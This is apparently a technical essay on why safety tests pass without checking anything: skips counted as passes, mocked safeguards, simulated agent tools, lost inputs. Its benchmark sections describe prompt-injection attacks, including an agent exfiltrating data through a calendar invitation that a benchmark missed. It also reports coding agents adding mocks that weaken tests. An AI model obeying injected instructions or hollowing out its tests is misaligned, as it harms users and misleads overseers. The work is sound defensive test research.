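Evaluation software has this problem too. According to the *Technical Contribution Guide* for Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made evaluations for UK AISI's Inspect framework, slow tests are off by default. These include full end-to-end runs and tests that build containers (isolated environments in which an agent can work). The main build skips them, and a separate nightly job runs them. Contributors should also run the relevant slow tests and try the evaluation on a few samples by hand, because the quick tests alone can't show that the whole evaluation still works.

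Skip conditions are code and can have bugs. The documentation for testthat, a testing framework for the statistics language R, contains an example. According to a comment, slow tests run only for people who opt in through an environment variable, but the line below it is `skip_if(Sys.getenv("RUN_SLOW_TESTS") == "true")`. Since `skip_if` skips when its condition is true, the slow tests are skipped for people who opted in and run for everyone else. The same page warns that if you accidentally skip too many tests, you can "trick yourself into believing your ...".

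Another bug affected the continuous integration (*ci*) tests in Transformers. To skip a test on one type of processor, a developer had written `return unittest.skip()`. This creates a skip marker and returns it without applying it to anything, so the test ended early and even pytest's own log wrongly counted it as a pass. The report for the affected tests showed "148 passed, 1 skipped" before the fix and "148 skipped" after it. The framework's log was also wrong in a similar case described in an Apache bug ticket, where tests in one class "report success when they are skipped".

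### The login test that didn't run

In May 2026, the developers of a test system for self-hosted web applications found a skip that was counted as a pass at every step. Their system installs an application, tests its upgrades, backups and restores, and then runs tests specific to that application. Some applications support single sign-on, which lets people log in through a separate identity server. The system has to set up that server before it can test the login.

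If the setup failed, pytest skipped every test that needed the identity server. For one application, these included the only test of single sign-on. The test file contained no other tests, so pytest skipped that one and exited with code 0. The system recorded the application's own tests as "pass", and the whole build showed success.

The developers had a good reason for the skip, since a temporary fault in the identity server shouldn't spoil the results for installation and backups. They kept it but changed how the build handles it. Each pytest run now writes the number of skipped login tests to a file, because pytest's exit code can't carry that number, and the main program adds up the numbers. The build fails if the application needs the identity server, the setup failed, and pytest skipped at least one login test, but the other results still stand.

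To demonstrate the fault, the developers simulated a failed setup and ran the real login test. pytest reported one skip and exited with code 0, and the new file contained the number 1. The developers had not yet tried the repair on a full deployment. This case also demonstrates a weakness, with no report that a broken login reached users.

### When broken software gets the fewest checks

In the login case, the skip happened because something had already gone wrong. Nearly all the skips Xu counted in the deployed agent's checks also occurred on broken builds. In that system, an AI judge scores each build. Separately, static checks examine the source code, and runtime checks test the finished build in a browser. The question was which of these checks were good enough to become hard gates, which can block a release by themselves.

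Xu called a build "broken" if the judge failed it or a user reported that it didn't work. A build was "acceptable" if the judge passed it, it went live and nobody complained. The runtime checks ran on a sample of 235 broken and 315 acceptable builds, and the static checks on 175 of each. For each of 13 checks, Xu then calculated

J = TPR − FPR

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of broken builds for which the check reports a problem. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable builds for which it reports one. A useful check has a J well above 0. With 13 checks, one could easily look useful by chance, so Xu applied a statistical correction that requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons.

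| Result | Number of checks | Example | Fired on broken builds | Fired on acceptable builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear difference after correction | 2 | Script errors | 63 of 235 | 15 of 315 |
| Possible difference that did not survive correction | 2 | Version pinning | 29 of 175 | 15 of 175 |
| Fired on almost everything | 3 | Editable schema | 174 of 175 | 175 of 175 |
| Fired on some of each, with no clear difference | 3 | Interaction test | 50 of 235 | 73 of 315 |
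| Never fired | 3 | Blank-screen detector | 0 of 235 | 0 of 315 |

Only two of the 13 checks clearly separated broken builds from acceptable ones. Even the best check, which looks for script errors, would make a poor gate. If 10% of all builds were broken, it would correctly flag 2.7% of builds and wrongly flag another 4.3%, so most of the builds it flagged would be acceptable.

A check that fires on everything is as uninformative as one that never fires, but people notice it sooner. The three that never fired included two versions of the blank-screen detector, which also missed all 90 blank builds in the separate set of labelled screenshots. A different threshold wouldn't have fixed the detector. Blank builds tend to be darker, but the best cut-off on average brightness would catch 84% of them while also flagging 66% of acceptable builds, so the detector needs to measure something else.

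The static checks always ran because they need only the source code, but in each of four runs the harness skipped the runtime probes on 15.6% to 16.6% of broken builds and on at most 0.3% of acceptable ones. One of these runs used four runtime checks that were not in the main sample, and its skip rate was almost the same, so the cause is very likely the harness and not any particular check.

These skips limit how many broken builds a runtime check can catch. To catch one, the check has to run on it and then fire:

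P(fires | broken) = P(runs | broken) × P(fires | runs and broken)

Let s be the share of broken builds that the harness skips. The first factor is then 1 − s. Call the second factor TPR_run, the detection rate on broken builds where the check ran. The detection rate in operation, with every skip recorded as a pass, is

TPR_op = (1 − s) × TPR_run

TPR_run can't exceed 1, so TPR_op can't exceed 1 − s. Across the four runs, s was 144/895, or about 0.16, so even a perfect runtime check would catch only about 84% of broken builds. A check that catches 80% when it runs, like the filter test in the earlier example, would catch 67% overall. Adding more runtime checks doesn't raise the limit, because they would all miss the same skipped builds. The limit doesn't apply to the script-error check, which ran on every build because it monitors the page as it loads instead of probing the loaded page. It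 is also the only runtime check that passed Xu's screen.

Recording skips as passes can even make a check seem to flag acceptable builds more often than broken ones. In Xu's counts, which treat skips as passes, the interaction test fired on 21% of broken builds and 23% of acceptable ones. But the harness had skipped the test on 39 broken builds and only one acceptable build. Among the builds where it ran, it fired on 26% of the broken ones and 23% of the acceptable ones. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

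The skip would have been a better alarm than most of the checks. Of the 145 skipped builds, 144 were broken. If 10% of all builds were broken and the skip rates stayed the same, about 95% of the skipped builds would be broken, compared with 38% of the builds flagged by the script-error check. The 95% figure is rough because it depends on a single acceptable build that was skipped. Even so, the harness was recording a strong warning sign as a pass. Counting an "unsafe to probe" skip as a failure would remove the 84% limit and add almost no false alarms.

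The judge also listed no issue in 32.5% of its rejections, so a person reviewing those builds couldn't tell from the record what was wrong with them.

The 84% shouldn't be assumed to hold for another system. The study covers one deployment over one short period, and Xu sampled builds that were easy to obtain. Users had less time to complain about the newest builds, so some broken ones may have counted as acceptable. One request could produce several builds, which makes the sample less informative than its size suggests. For most checks, Xu could measure only whether they predicted a broken build, so a check that failed the screen may still detect the fault it is named for.

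### How bad could the missing results be?

Most teams can't look up what the skipped tests would have found, but they can work out the best and worst cases. Suppose a suite has N tests, of which f failed and s were skips (s is now a number of tests, not a share). If every skipped test would have passed, the failure rate is f/N. If every one would have failed, it is (f + s)/N. The rate for a complete run must lie between the two:

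f/N ≤ failure rate ≤ (f + s)/N

If 5 of 500 tests fail and 40 are skipped, the true failure rate is between 1% and 9%. Counting the skips as passes gives 1%. Leaving them out gives 5/460, or 1.1%, which is accurate only if the skipped tests would have failed about as often as the others. If the skips resembled those in Xu's harness, nearly all 40 would have failed and the true rate would be close to 9%.

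A sample report from Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, shows how much a pass rate can depend on how skips are counted. The report in DN6 (2025), in *[CI] Some improvements to Nightly reports summaries* lists 2,429 tests, of which 2,121 passed, 11 failed and 293 were skipped. It gives a "success rate" of 87.32%, which is the number of passes divided by all tests. Leaving out the skips would give 99.5%. The failure rate would be 0.5% if all the skipped tests would have passed and 12.5% if they would all have failed, or 12.7% if the four tests missing from these categories also failed. Many of the skips are probably harmless mismatches between a test and the machine, so the true rate may well be near the lower end, though the totals alone can't confirm that.

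A team can narrow the range by combining runs from several machines. If other machines run 35 of the 40 skipped tests and all 35 pass, only five results are missing and the upper bound falls from 9% to 2%. The runs have to test the same version of the software, because a pass from last night doesn't cover a change someone merged this morning.

The bounds also hold only if the tests that ran were sound. If some of the 455 passes were vacuous, the true failure rate could be higher than 9%.

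For a safety suite, it is better to calculate the bounds separately for each safeguard. If one of 500 tests is skipped and the rest pass, the failure rate is between 0% and 0.2%, which looks excellent. But if the skipped test is the only one that checks the content filter, the range for the filter is 0% to 100%. The single sign-on test was also skipped, and it was the only test of its safeguard.

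## What does a safety test still check when parts of the system are mocked?

A mock replaces part of the system with a stand-in, and if that part is the safeguard being tested, a pass is vacuous. This is harder to notice than a skipped test, which leaves a record that it did not run. A test with a mock runs from start to finish and executes all its assertions, so neither a skip count nor a search for rotten green tests will flag it.

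Developers use mocks because real components can be slow, expensive or unpredictable. The testing literature distinguishes five kinds, which Hora and Robbes (2026) list in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, but in everyday use "mock" covers all of them.

| Kind | What it does | Example for a chat service |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | Fills a gap and does nothing | A blank user profile |
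| Stub | Returns a fixed answer | A language model that always gives the same reply |
| Spy | Records how the program used it | A log that keeps every message for the test to inspect |
| Mock, in the strict sense | Checks that the program used it as expected | A billing system that must receive exactly one charge |
| Fake | Works, but in a simplified way | A small database in memory |

A fake database makes tests fast. A stub isolates the code under test, so a network fault can't make the test fail. A stub can also produce errors that are hard to trigger in a real component, such as a timeout in a content filter.

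### The filter test with different mocks

Suppose the chat service handles each request like this:

```python
def handle(request, content_filter, model):
    if content_filter(request):
        return Reply(blocked=True, text="")
    return Reply(blocked=False, text=model(request))
```

The original filter test called `send`, which contacts the running service and therefore uses the real filter. To save time and money, a developer might replace `send` with a mock:

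```python
from unittest.mock import Mock

send = Mock()                       # no longer calls the chat service
send.return_value.blocked = True

def test_filter_blocks_disallowed_requests():
    ...   # same body as before
```

The test still reads all 200 requests, runs 200 assertions and passes. But the value of `reply.blocked` now comes from the line above the test, so the test checks only its own setup and would still pass if someone deleted the filter.

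The test would pass even without the line that sets `blocked`, because Python's `Mock` creates any attribute that code accesses, and the new attribute counts as true. The stricter `assert reply.blocked is True` would fail in that case, but it would still pass when the test itself sets `blocked` to `True`.

A better choice is to keep the filter and replace the language model behind it:

```python
from chat_service import handle, content_filter   # the real filter

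def compliant_model(request):
    return "Sure, here is how to do that."

def test_filter_blocks_disallowed_requests():
    with open("disallowed_requests.json") as f:
        requests = json.load(f)
    for request in requests:
        reply = handle(request, content_filter, compliant_model)
        assert reply.blocked, f"not blocked: {request}"
```

This test never contacts the language model, but the real filter determines `blocked` for each request. If the filter lets a request through, the stub answers it and the test fails. Because the test calls `handle` directly, it can't show whether the deployed service has the filter switched on.

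This arrangement also depends on where the filter runs. Some content filters are themselves models that a service calls over the network. If the test mocks the network, it also mocks the filter, so it again checks its own setup instead of the filter.

Replacing the filter makes sense when the test is about the code around it:

```python
def test_request_is_blocked_when_filter_times_out():
    slow_filter = Mock(side_effect=TimeoutError)
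    reply = handle("any request", slow_filter, compliant_model)
    assert reply.blocked
```

With `handle` as written, the timeout causes an uncaught error and the test fails. If a developer catches the error and passes the request to the model, the service becomes fail-open (it treats a failed check as permission), and the test still fails. The test passes only when `handle` blocks the request.

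Tracing the value in an assertion back to the code that produced it shows what a test with mocks checks. If the mock's setup produced the value, the assertion can't reveal a fault in the product.

### Three ways a mock can empty a test

A safeguard can be replaced by accident. In pytest, a shared setup file can install a mock for every test in a folder. A team might do this to keep its ordinary tests from running up charges with a model provider. If someone later adds a safety test to that folder, the mock applies to that test too, even though there is no sign of it in the test's own file.

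A mock can also be right at first and become wrong when the real component changes, which is called mock drift. Suppose the filter sends each request to a hosted classifier and blocks it if the classifier returns the label "harmful". The tests use a stub that returns the same label. If the classifier's developers rename the label to "unsafe", the filter in production still checks for "harmful" and blocks nothing, while the tests continue to pass. Hora and Robbes point out that a passing test with mocks is reassuring only if the mocks match the real components, which is hard to ensure as the code evolves.

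The remaining problem is a test that asserts only that a call took place:

```python
def test_service_uses_filter():
    content_filter = Mock(return_value=False)
    handle("a disallowed request", content_filter, compliant_model)
    content_filter.assert_called_once()
```

This shows that `handle` calls the filter, but `handle` could ignore the result and the test would still pass. Hora and Robbes reproduce a test of this form from MLflow, a machine learning toolkit. It replaces an evaluation function with a mock, calls a newer function that should pass its data along, and asserts that the mock received one call. That is enough to check that the newer function accepts data without a certain column, but it would not be enough for a test named "filter blocks disallowed requests".

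### Partial remedies

| Remedy | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the mock from the real function's signature (its name and arguments) | A call with arguments that the real function doesn't accept | Changes in what the function returns or does |
| Run a contract test, which makes the same checks on the mock and the real component | Differences in the cases it covers | Differences in other cases, and changes since its last run |
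| Keep one end-to-end path without mocks | A missing, disabled or wrongly connected filter | Rare errors, and faults that the chosen requests don't trigger |

A signature check wouldn't detect the renamed label, because the classifier still accepts the same arguments. A contract test could detect it by sending a known disallowed request to the real classifier and checking for the label "harmful". But the contract test needs network access and probably an API key, so a build server may skip it, as it skipped the original filter test when the key was missing.

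*Mimicking Production Behavior with Generated Mocks* (2022) describes RICK, a tool that also builds mocks, but from data recorded while a program is in real use. Such mocks avoid a programmer's mistaken guesses about how a component behaves, but they can go out of date like any other mock.

An end-to-end test matters most for a safety suite because it is the only one of these remedies that would reliably detect that someone had removed the filter from the service. The original filter test runs end to end, so a team that adds faster versions with mocks should keep the original.

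### How developers use mocks

Mocks are common in ordinary software. According to a study cited in *Mimicking Production Behavior with Generated Mocks*, 66% of 264 Apache Software Foundation projects use them. *Exploring Challenges in Test Mocking* (2025) summarises work by Spadini and colleagues, who inspected more than 2,000 uses of mocks and surveyed over 100 developers. The developers mostly mocked infrastructure and rarely classes specific to their program's domain. Keeping mocks consistent with the real code was a key challenge.

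Mocking infrastructure is sensible in most programs because the program's own logic still runs. It is riskier when another company hosts a safeguard. A hosted content filter looks like infrastructure to the chat service's developers because it is slow, costs money and is reached over a network. They may therefore mock it by default, even though it is the component a safety test most needs to include.

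### Mocks in tests written by coding agents

Hora and Robbes examined 1,254,878 commits (saved changes to a project's code) from 2025. The commits came from 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects with configuration files for Claude Code, GitHub Copilot or Cursor. They counted a commit as an agent commit if it named a coding agent as its author or co-author, and used all other commits as the comparison group.

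They then looked for commits that changed a test file and added a name containing a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake". They checked 100 of these commits by hand and confirmed 94.

| | Agent commits | Other commits |
|---|---|---|
| All commits | 48,563 | 1,206,315 |
| Commits that changed tests | 11,035 (23%) | 158,326 (13%) |
| Commits that changed tests and added mocks | 3,934 | 40,966 |
| Share of test commits that added mocks | 36% | 26% |

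The 36% and 26% are shares of the commits that changed tests. Among all commits, the shares are about 8% for agents and 3% for the comparison group. Agents' share is higher partly because they changed tests more often.

The difference is smaller when agents and people work on the same project. In 282 projects with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 27% for agents and 24% for others, a negligible standardised effect. In 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits, the medians were 36% and 28%, a small one. Some of the overall gap therefore probably comes from differences between projects that use agents heavily and those that don't.

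The comparison group isn't purely human, because a commit can contain AI-written code without naming an agent. An agent that writes new tests will also introduce more new names than a person who edits old ones, so the type of work could explain part of the gap. The study is good evidence that agents added mocks somewhat more often in 2025, but it can't show that they did so when a person would have used the real component.

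It also can't show that agents' tests miss more faults, because Hora and Robbes did not run the tests on broken software or judge whether each mock was appropriate. They counted a mock of the system clock the same as a mock of a content filter. To measure the difference in missed faults, someone would have to put faults into the real components and compare how many each group of tests catches.

Some teams give their coding agents instructions about mocks. In October 2025, Hora and Robbes found about 112,000 instruction files for Claude Code on GitHub, of which 102,000 mentioned tests and 13,000 mentioned mocks. The file for browser-use, a library that lets language models operate a web browser, includes the instruction "Never mock anything in tests", with an exception for the language model. Two of the five agent commits that added mocks to that project still seemed to break this rule.

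The exception is reasonable for a library whose tests mostly concern its own code. A test of whether a model refuses harmful requests would need the opposite rule, which would allow mocks for almost anything except the model.

### Simulated tools in agent safety tests

An AI agent can send emails, delete files or transfer money, so testers usually give it simulated tools. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, classified 40 benchmarks and found only one that runs on live systems.

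A test of an agent can reasonably use simulated tools, as long as the agent's choices can still change the result. Suppose an agent has to pay a bill that contains a hidden instruction to send the user's savings to an attacker (a technique called prompt injection). If the simulated `transfer_money` tool rejects payments to unknown accounts, the savings stay in the user's account whether the agent ignores the instruction or obeys it. A grader that checks only the final balance would pass the agent in both cases.

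If a real bank has the same rule, a test of the whole product should include it. But that test can't show how the agent would behave with a bank that accepts the payment.

*LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 570 cases, is designed to avoid this problem. Language models write each case's instruction, simulated tools and grading criterion from a template, and people review the result. In the template for prompt injection, the tools must not contain permission checks, so that the test measures "the agent's own decision-making". In two other templates, for ambiguous requests and for wasteful plans, the tools must not reject what the agent asks for.

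A judge model reads the full record of each run. If the agent starts a harmful step, the run counts as unsafe even if the tool then fails. If a technical fault occurs before the agent has done anything wrong and prevents a verdict, the judge labels the run "execution_failed", and Chen and colleagues leave it out of the safety rate.

The permissive tools matter most when a request is ambiguous. If a user asks for a transfer to "the other account" and there are three, a real tool might report an error and give the agent a second chance. In LPS-Bench, the tool accepts the agent's guess and reports success. Across 13 models released by the end of 2025, the average safe rate on these cases was 7.35%. That rate fairly measures how often the agents asked before acting, but it probably overstates the harm they would do in a system that requires confirmation.

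Another option is to leave realistic checks in the tools and record the attempts they block. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades runs on a scale from L0 to L6. A run is L0 if the agent refuses the harmful act, and L1 if the agent attempts it but a control blocks it. A pass-or-fail score would combine the two, although the agent itself behaved safely only in the L0 run.

### Emulated tools and tools with real state

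ToolEmu, an early agent safety benchmark, uses a language model to simulate tools. When the agent calls a tool, GPT-4 makes up a plausible response, and another model grades the run. According to Li and colleagues, the benchmark covers 311 tools in 144 test cases, and this approach takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours to build a real test environment.

Human reviewers confirmed that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were real risks. The remaining 31.2%, which Li and colleagues call a false positive rate, is the share of reported failures that reviewers did not confirm. It doesn't measure how often safe runs trigger false alarms, or how many harmful runs ToolEmu missed, which is the number that matters for vacuous passes.

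Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, took a different approach to testing for prompt injection. Their tools are ordinary code that reads and changes a shared state, such as an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. A typical test goes as follows:

1. The benchmark fills the environment with harmless data and hides the attacker's instruction in an email or file.
2. The agent receives an ordinary task that makes it read that email or file.
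3. Each tool call changes the state. If the agent sends a message, for example, the message appears in the environment.
4. After the run, a short program inspects the state to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted.

Debenedetti and colleagues avoided an emulator because the hidden instruction could fool it as well as the agent. An emulator has to read the malicious email to produce it as a tool's output, and a model that grades the run may read it again. A successful attack could then also corrupt the test result. Ordinary code avoids this problem because instructions in its data don't affect it.

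According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo can also check its own tools by giving the agent the attacker's task as if it came from the user. If the agent completes the task, the tools allow the harmful act. If it doesn't, either a tool prevents the act or the agent is too weak to carry it out, so passing the corresponding attack test is weak evidence of safety.

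Checking the final state has a weakness too, because the program detects only the kinds of harm it was written to check for. Owiredu-Ashley tested GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo with a defence that removed the email tool. The official attack success rate fell from 40% to 0%. But in one run the agent had invited the attacker's address to a calendar event and put the stolen information in the invitation. The benchmark checked for an email, so it counted the run as a successful defence. Owiredu-Ashley's own grader found the leak by searching for the attacker's address in every action that could have an effect.

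*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. It resets the state of its simulated services before every run, and a judge model examines the state changes, tool calls and network activity. This could catch leaks that a narrow check misses, but hidden instructions in the record could again mislead the judge.

| Benchmark | What responds to a tool call | Does one action affect later ones? | What decides whether the run was harmful |
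|---|---|---|---|
| ToolEmu | A language model | Only if the model keeps its story consistent | A model |
| LPS-Bench | Code written for that case | The templates forbid shared variables and files | A model that reads the whole record |
| AgentDojo | Code with a shared state | Yes | A program that inspects the state |
| HarnessRisk | Mock services with state | Yes | A model that reads the record and the state changes |

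Tool results need to stay consistent from one action to the next because agents check their own work. In LPS-Bench, an agent may delete a file with one tool and still find it in another tool's list. Emulators struggle to stay consistent on long tasks. *EnvSimBench* (2026), a benchmark for simulators, cites evidence that language models predict a program's behaviour less accurately as more of its updates depend on each other.

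Simulated tools can have contract tests too. *MCP-Persona* (2026) took 50 recorded interactions with the real tools of Lark, an office platform, half of which had succeeded and half failed. It recreated the starting state of each one and compared the simulated tools' responses with the real ones. Tools simulated from documentation alone gave generic error messages instead of the server's specific ones, so an agent that reads the error before deciding what to do next might behave differently in the test.

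How much simulation changes safety results is less clear. Li and colleagues argue that more realistic environments reveal more unsafe behaviour. They compare unsafe rates of 50% to 86% in OpenAgentSafety, which runs real tools in containers, with a failure rate of 23.9% in ToolEmu. But these benchmarks use different tasks and agents, so the gap could have other causes.

*STAGE-Claw* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, though it measures task completion instead of safety. It compares runs of the same tasks with real changes to the tools' state and with text that only described the changes. The text version raised one model's score from 59.78 to 66.71 and another's from 59.74 to 64.57, because it hid failures such as files that the agent never created. In a safety test, a text simulation could cause the test to miss harmful side effects or to count harm that the agent would have failed to carry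 out.

Testers may also replace the agent harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and permissions. Bai and colleagues ran the same 128 cases with GLM-5.2 in three harnesses. Attacks succeeded in 12.6% of runs in Nanobot, 23.8% in Hermes and 54.7% in OpenClaw. A team that tests its model in Nanobot and then releases it in OpenClaw could face more than four times the attack success rate it measured.

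## What happens when the input a test relies on has changed or never arrives?

A test can run all its assertions against the real system and still show very little if its input isn't what its author had in mind. Property-based testing is one of the few kinds of testing that deal with this openly. A developer states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a tool generates random inputs in search of one that breaks it. For example, a disallowed request should stay blocked if someone puts other text in front of it. With Hypothesis, a Python library, a test of that rule looks like this:

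```python
from hypothesis import assume, given, strategies as st

@given(st.sampled_from(DISALLOWED_REQUESTS), st.text())
def test_padding_does_not_unblock(disallowed, padding):
    message = padding + " " + disallowed
    assume(len(message) <= MAX_LENGTH)   # longer messages get an error
    assert handle(message, content_filter, compliant_model).blocked
```

The `assume` line sets the precondition. If a generated message is too long, Hypothesis discards it and tries another. Hypothesis fails the test if it discards far more inputs than it keeps, or if it finds no valid input at all. So if someone changes `MAX_LENGTH` from 4,000 to 4 by mistake, this test fails, whereas it would pass if it used an early `return` instead of `assume`.

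QuickCheck, the Haskell tool that popularized property-based testing, reports giving up as a separate result from passing or failing. By default, it tries to find 100 valid inputs and gives up after discarding 1,000 invalid ones. It prints how many inputs it tested and how many it discarded.

The counts don't show whether the remaining inputs test the code well. Suppose a function requires a sorted list, and the tool generates lists in random order. A list of n different items is sorted with probability 1/n!, which is 1 in 120 for five items and about 1 in 3.6 million for ten. Nearly all the lists that remain will have three items or fewer. It is better to generate valid inputs directly, in this case by sorting each list.

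Most other tests don't count discarded inputs. The original filter test uses whatever is in its file, and many larger tools do the same.

### Code that a scanner never reads

Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, examined 12 open-source tools that use language models to look for security flaws in code. When such a tool reports no findings, the code may be clean, or the model may have read the flawed code and missed the flaw. The flaw may also never have reached the model, or may have been lost between the model and the report. The report usually looks the same in all of these cases.

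To decide whether a loss was silent, Evron applies two rules:

1. Only what reaches the user counts. That includes the report, comments on a pull request, the exit status and any file that the documentation names as an output. Console messages and logs don't count.
2. The loss is disclosed if one of these outputs names the missing item, or contains a count of skipped items that changed because of the loss and can be tied to it. A total that merely got smaller is not enough.

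Four cases from the study show how the rules work:

| What the tool left out | What the user can find | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code reviewer dropped a finding in a Markdown file | Nothing in the pull request comment, but the full finding in a documented results file | Disclosed |
| Visa's scanner excluded a file in a `tests` folder | A count of one exclusion under `tests` | Disclosed |
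| OpenAnt ignored a file with no extension | A total that is one lower, and a "skipped" message on the console | Silent |
| Cisco's scanner and RepoAudit ignored the same kind of file | Nothing | Silent |

The first verdict is lenient, because many reviewers read only the comment. The strict rule about totals is justified. If half the entries disappeared from the filter test's file, the test would accurately report "100 requests checked", and only someone who remembered that there should be 200 would notice anything wrong.

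Evron lists 13 points at which a tool can lose a flaw. At five of them, the cause is an ordinary engineering decision:

- **File types.** Six of the 12 tools select files by their extension, at least in some modes. OpenAnt uses the extension to work out a file's programming language, so it never reads an executable script called `deploy`. Renaming the script to `deploy.py` brings it back. Linux doesn't need the extension to run the script.
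- **Keywords.** One tool skips any path that contains a word such as "log", presumably to avoid log files. That rule also excludes `auth/login.py`.
- **Limits.** OpenAnt has an option that ranks pieces of code by priority, analyses the top ones and drops the rest without notice.
- **Old results.** A tool called raptor stores the model's verdicts and, by default, keeps them forever. It looks them up by the exact request to the model, without regard to its own version. After an update to raptor that leaves the request unchanged, unchanged code still gets its old "clean" verdict. Capital One's VulnHunter has a resume option that skips any repository with an existing results file, even if the code has changed since.
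- **Rules that never run.** The documentation for raptor describes eight custom queries, but no scan runs them. Visa's scanner includes a complete analyser for unsafe deserialisation (turning stored data back into program objects in a way an attacker can exploit), and none of the configurations it ships with turns the analyser on.

Other losses happen after the model has answered, for instance when a program can't read the reply and treats it as "no vulnerability".

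All 12 tools had at least one silent loss. This shows that such losses are easy to introduce, but not how many real flaws they hide. Evron mostly read source code, ran some steps on planted inputs, and looked hardest at OpenAnt and raptor, which Evron helps to maintain. Evron's explanation is still convincing. Someone writes a rule to describe typical code, such as "Python files end in .py", and the rule ends up determining what gets analysed.

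The filter test could easily develop the same fault. Suppose the team replaces its single file of requests with a folder, and the test loads everything that matches `*.json`. If a colleague then adds `weapons.jsonl` (JSONL is a common format with one entry per line), the test never reads the new file and continues to pass.

### Answer options that got lost on the way

An input can also arrive incomplete. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether safety scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold, meaning software that adds steps such as planning, tool use or review around the model. Six models answered 2,617 test items in four ways:

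- directly
- with a loop of reasoning and simple tools (ReAct)
- with a second copy of the model as a critic
- with map-reduce, in which the model splits a question into sub-questions, separate calls ("workers") answer them, and a final call combines the answers

The items came from tests of social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusals. Of the 62,808 planned answers, 60,112 remained after exclusions.

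Some of those exclusions were also cases of the wrong input. For 2,000 of the answers labelled Gemini 3 Pro, the provider had used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. In another 66 records, the stored prompt belonged to a different item. A score computed from these records would have looked normal.

Map-reduce lowered the overall share of safe answers from 75.9% to 68.6%, while the other two scaffolds changed it by less than one percentage point. Most of the items were multiple-choice, but each worker received only its own sub-question. When Gringras recorded 150 map-reduce runs, signs of answer options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. The final call still had the full question, but the workers were mostly answering open questions in a test designed to be multiple-choice.

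To measure how much the missing options mattered, Gringras added them back to every worker's prompt and reran 200 items on five models. Of the 1,000 answers in each condition, 854 were safe when the models answered directly, 681 under map-reduce, and 784 under map-reduce with the options restored. Restoring the options therefore recovered about 60% of the lost safe answers, but the share varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 29 of its 32, while Llama 4 recovered none of its 15. The new prompt also told workers to consider the options, which may explain part of the gain.

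A missing input can make a model look better or worse. On the sycophancy items, map-reduce lowered the share of non-sycophantic answers from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 but raised it from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. The average over all five models changed by only 0.4 points. Gringras could not establish why Llama 4's score rose, and a team testing only that model might have concluded that the scaffold made it safer.

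### Items that tested something else

The sycophancy items in those results were replacements. The study design that Gringras registered in advance included 500 items meant to measure sycophancy, but they turned out to be factual questions about AI models, such as whether the model uses self-attention (a standard component of language models). A model can answer such questions correctly and still flatter users. Gringras added 500 real sycophancy items and kept the old ones as a comparison task with no safety content.

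Both sets went through the same scaffolds, so comparing their scores shows how the mistake would have changed the results. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered directly, it scored almost the same on both, 49.2% on the factual questions and 49.0% on the sycophancy items. Under map-reduce, its score rose by 10.8 points on the factual questions and fell by 16.8 points on the sycophancy items. Under the original label, the rise on the factual questions would have been reported as a safety improvement, even though the model's decline on the sycophancy items was the largest of any model.

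Someone had to read the items to catch this. No check on the software would have caught it, because the file loaded, the models received every question and the scoring worked.

### A scoring rule on unfamiliar text

The program that scores an answer depends on its input too. An earlier version of Gringras's paper used keywords to decide whether a model had refused a request. The later version used a judge model, as the registered plan required. Over 11,622 answers, the two methods had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

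The keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. It put the share of intermediate calls that leaked information at 39.3%, compared with 4.4% for the judge. On borderline requests, DeepSeek's result fell by 14.2 points under the keyword rule but rose by 3.6 under the judge. Only the drop in unnecessary refusals under map-reduce was similar, at 15.3 and 13.7 points. The keyword rule had worked on short refusals, but Gringras attributes its errors here to the long reasoning that scaffolds produce, which it misclassified as partial compliance.

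The judge isn't a perfect reference either. A second judge model gave the same verdict on 94.7% of the records compared, but in a separate small check with a third model, agreement on this benchmark was only moderate (a kappa of 0.49). No human rescored the answers. The study is therefore better evidence that the findings depend on the scoring method than that a particular method is right.

### Edits that never reached the scorer

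Some researchers check a benchmark by editing its questions. The score should stay the same after a cosmetic edit, such as labelling the options 1, 2, 3 instead of A, B, C, but should usually change after an edit to a question's meaning. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, ran this kind of check on five safety benchmarks with two small open models and recorded the faults they found in their own software.

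In one case, a function was meant to change the style of the option labels by writing the new style to a field called `label_style`. The code that originally built the prompts read that field, but the researchers had since moved the scoring to a new file, which built its own prompts and ignored the field. The scorer received the same text before and after the edit, so the scores didn't change, and label style appeared to have no effect on the benchmark.

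The researchers call this a silent no-op and measure it with a rate:

silent no-op rate = edited prompts identical to the original / all edited prompts

For the label change, the share of edits that failed was 100% on both TruthfulQA and BBQ in the prompts that the scorer read, but only 0.2% and 1.8%, respectively, in the prompts from the old code. A check on the old code's prompts would therefore have reported that nearly all the edits had worked.

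If a scorer always gives the same result for the same prompt, an identical prompt contributes a change of zero. Let r be the silent no-op rate and d the average change in score where the edit did arrive. The measured effect is then

(1 − r) × d

The researchers require r to be below 20%, so up to a fifth of the effect can still be lost. That seems lenient for an edit that a program applies to every question, since comparing two strings takes almost no compute. It makes more sense for edits that replace particular words, because some questions don't contain those words.

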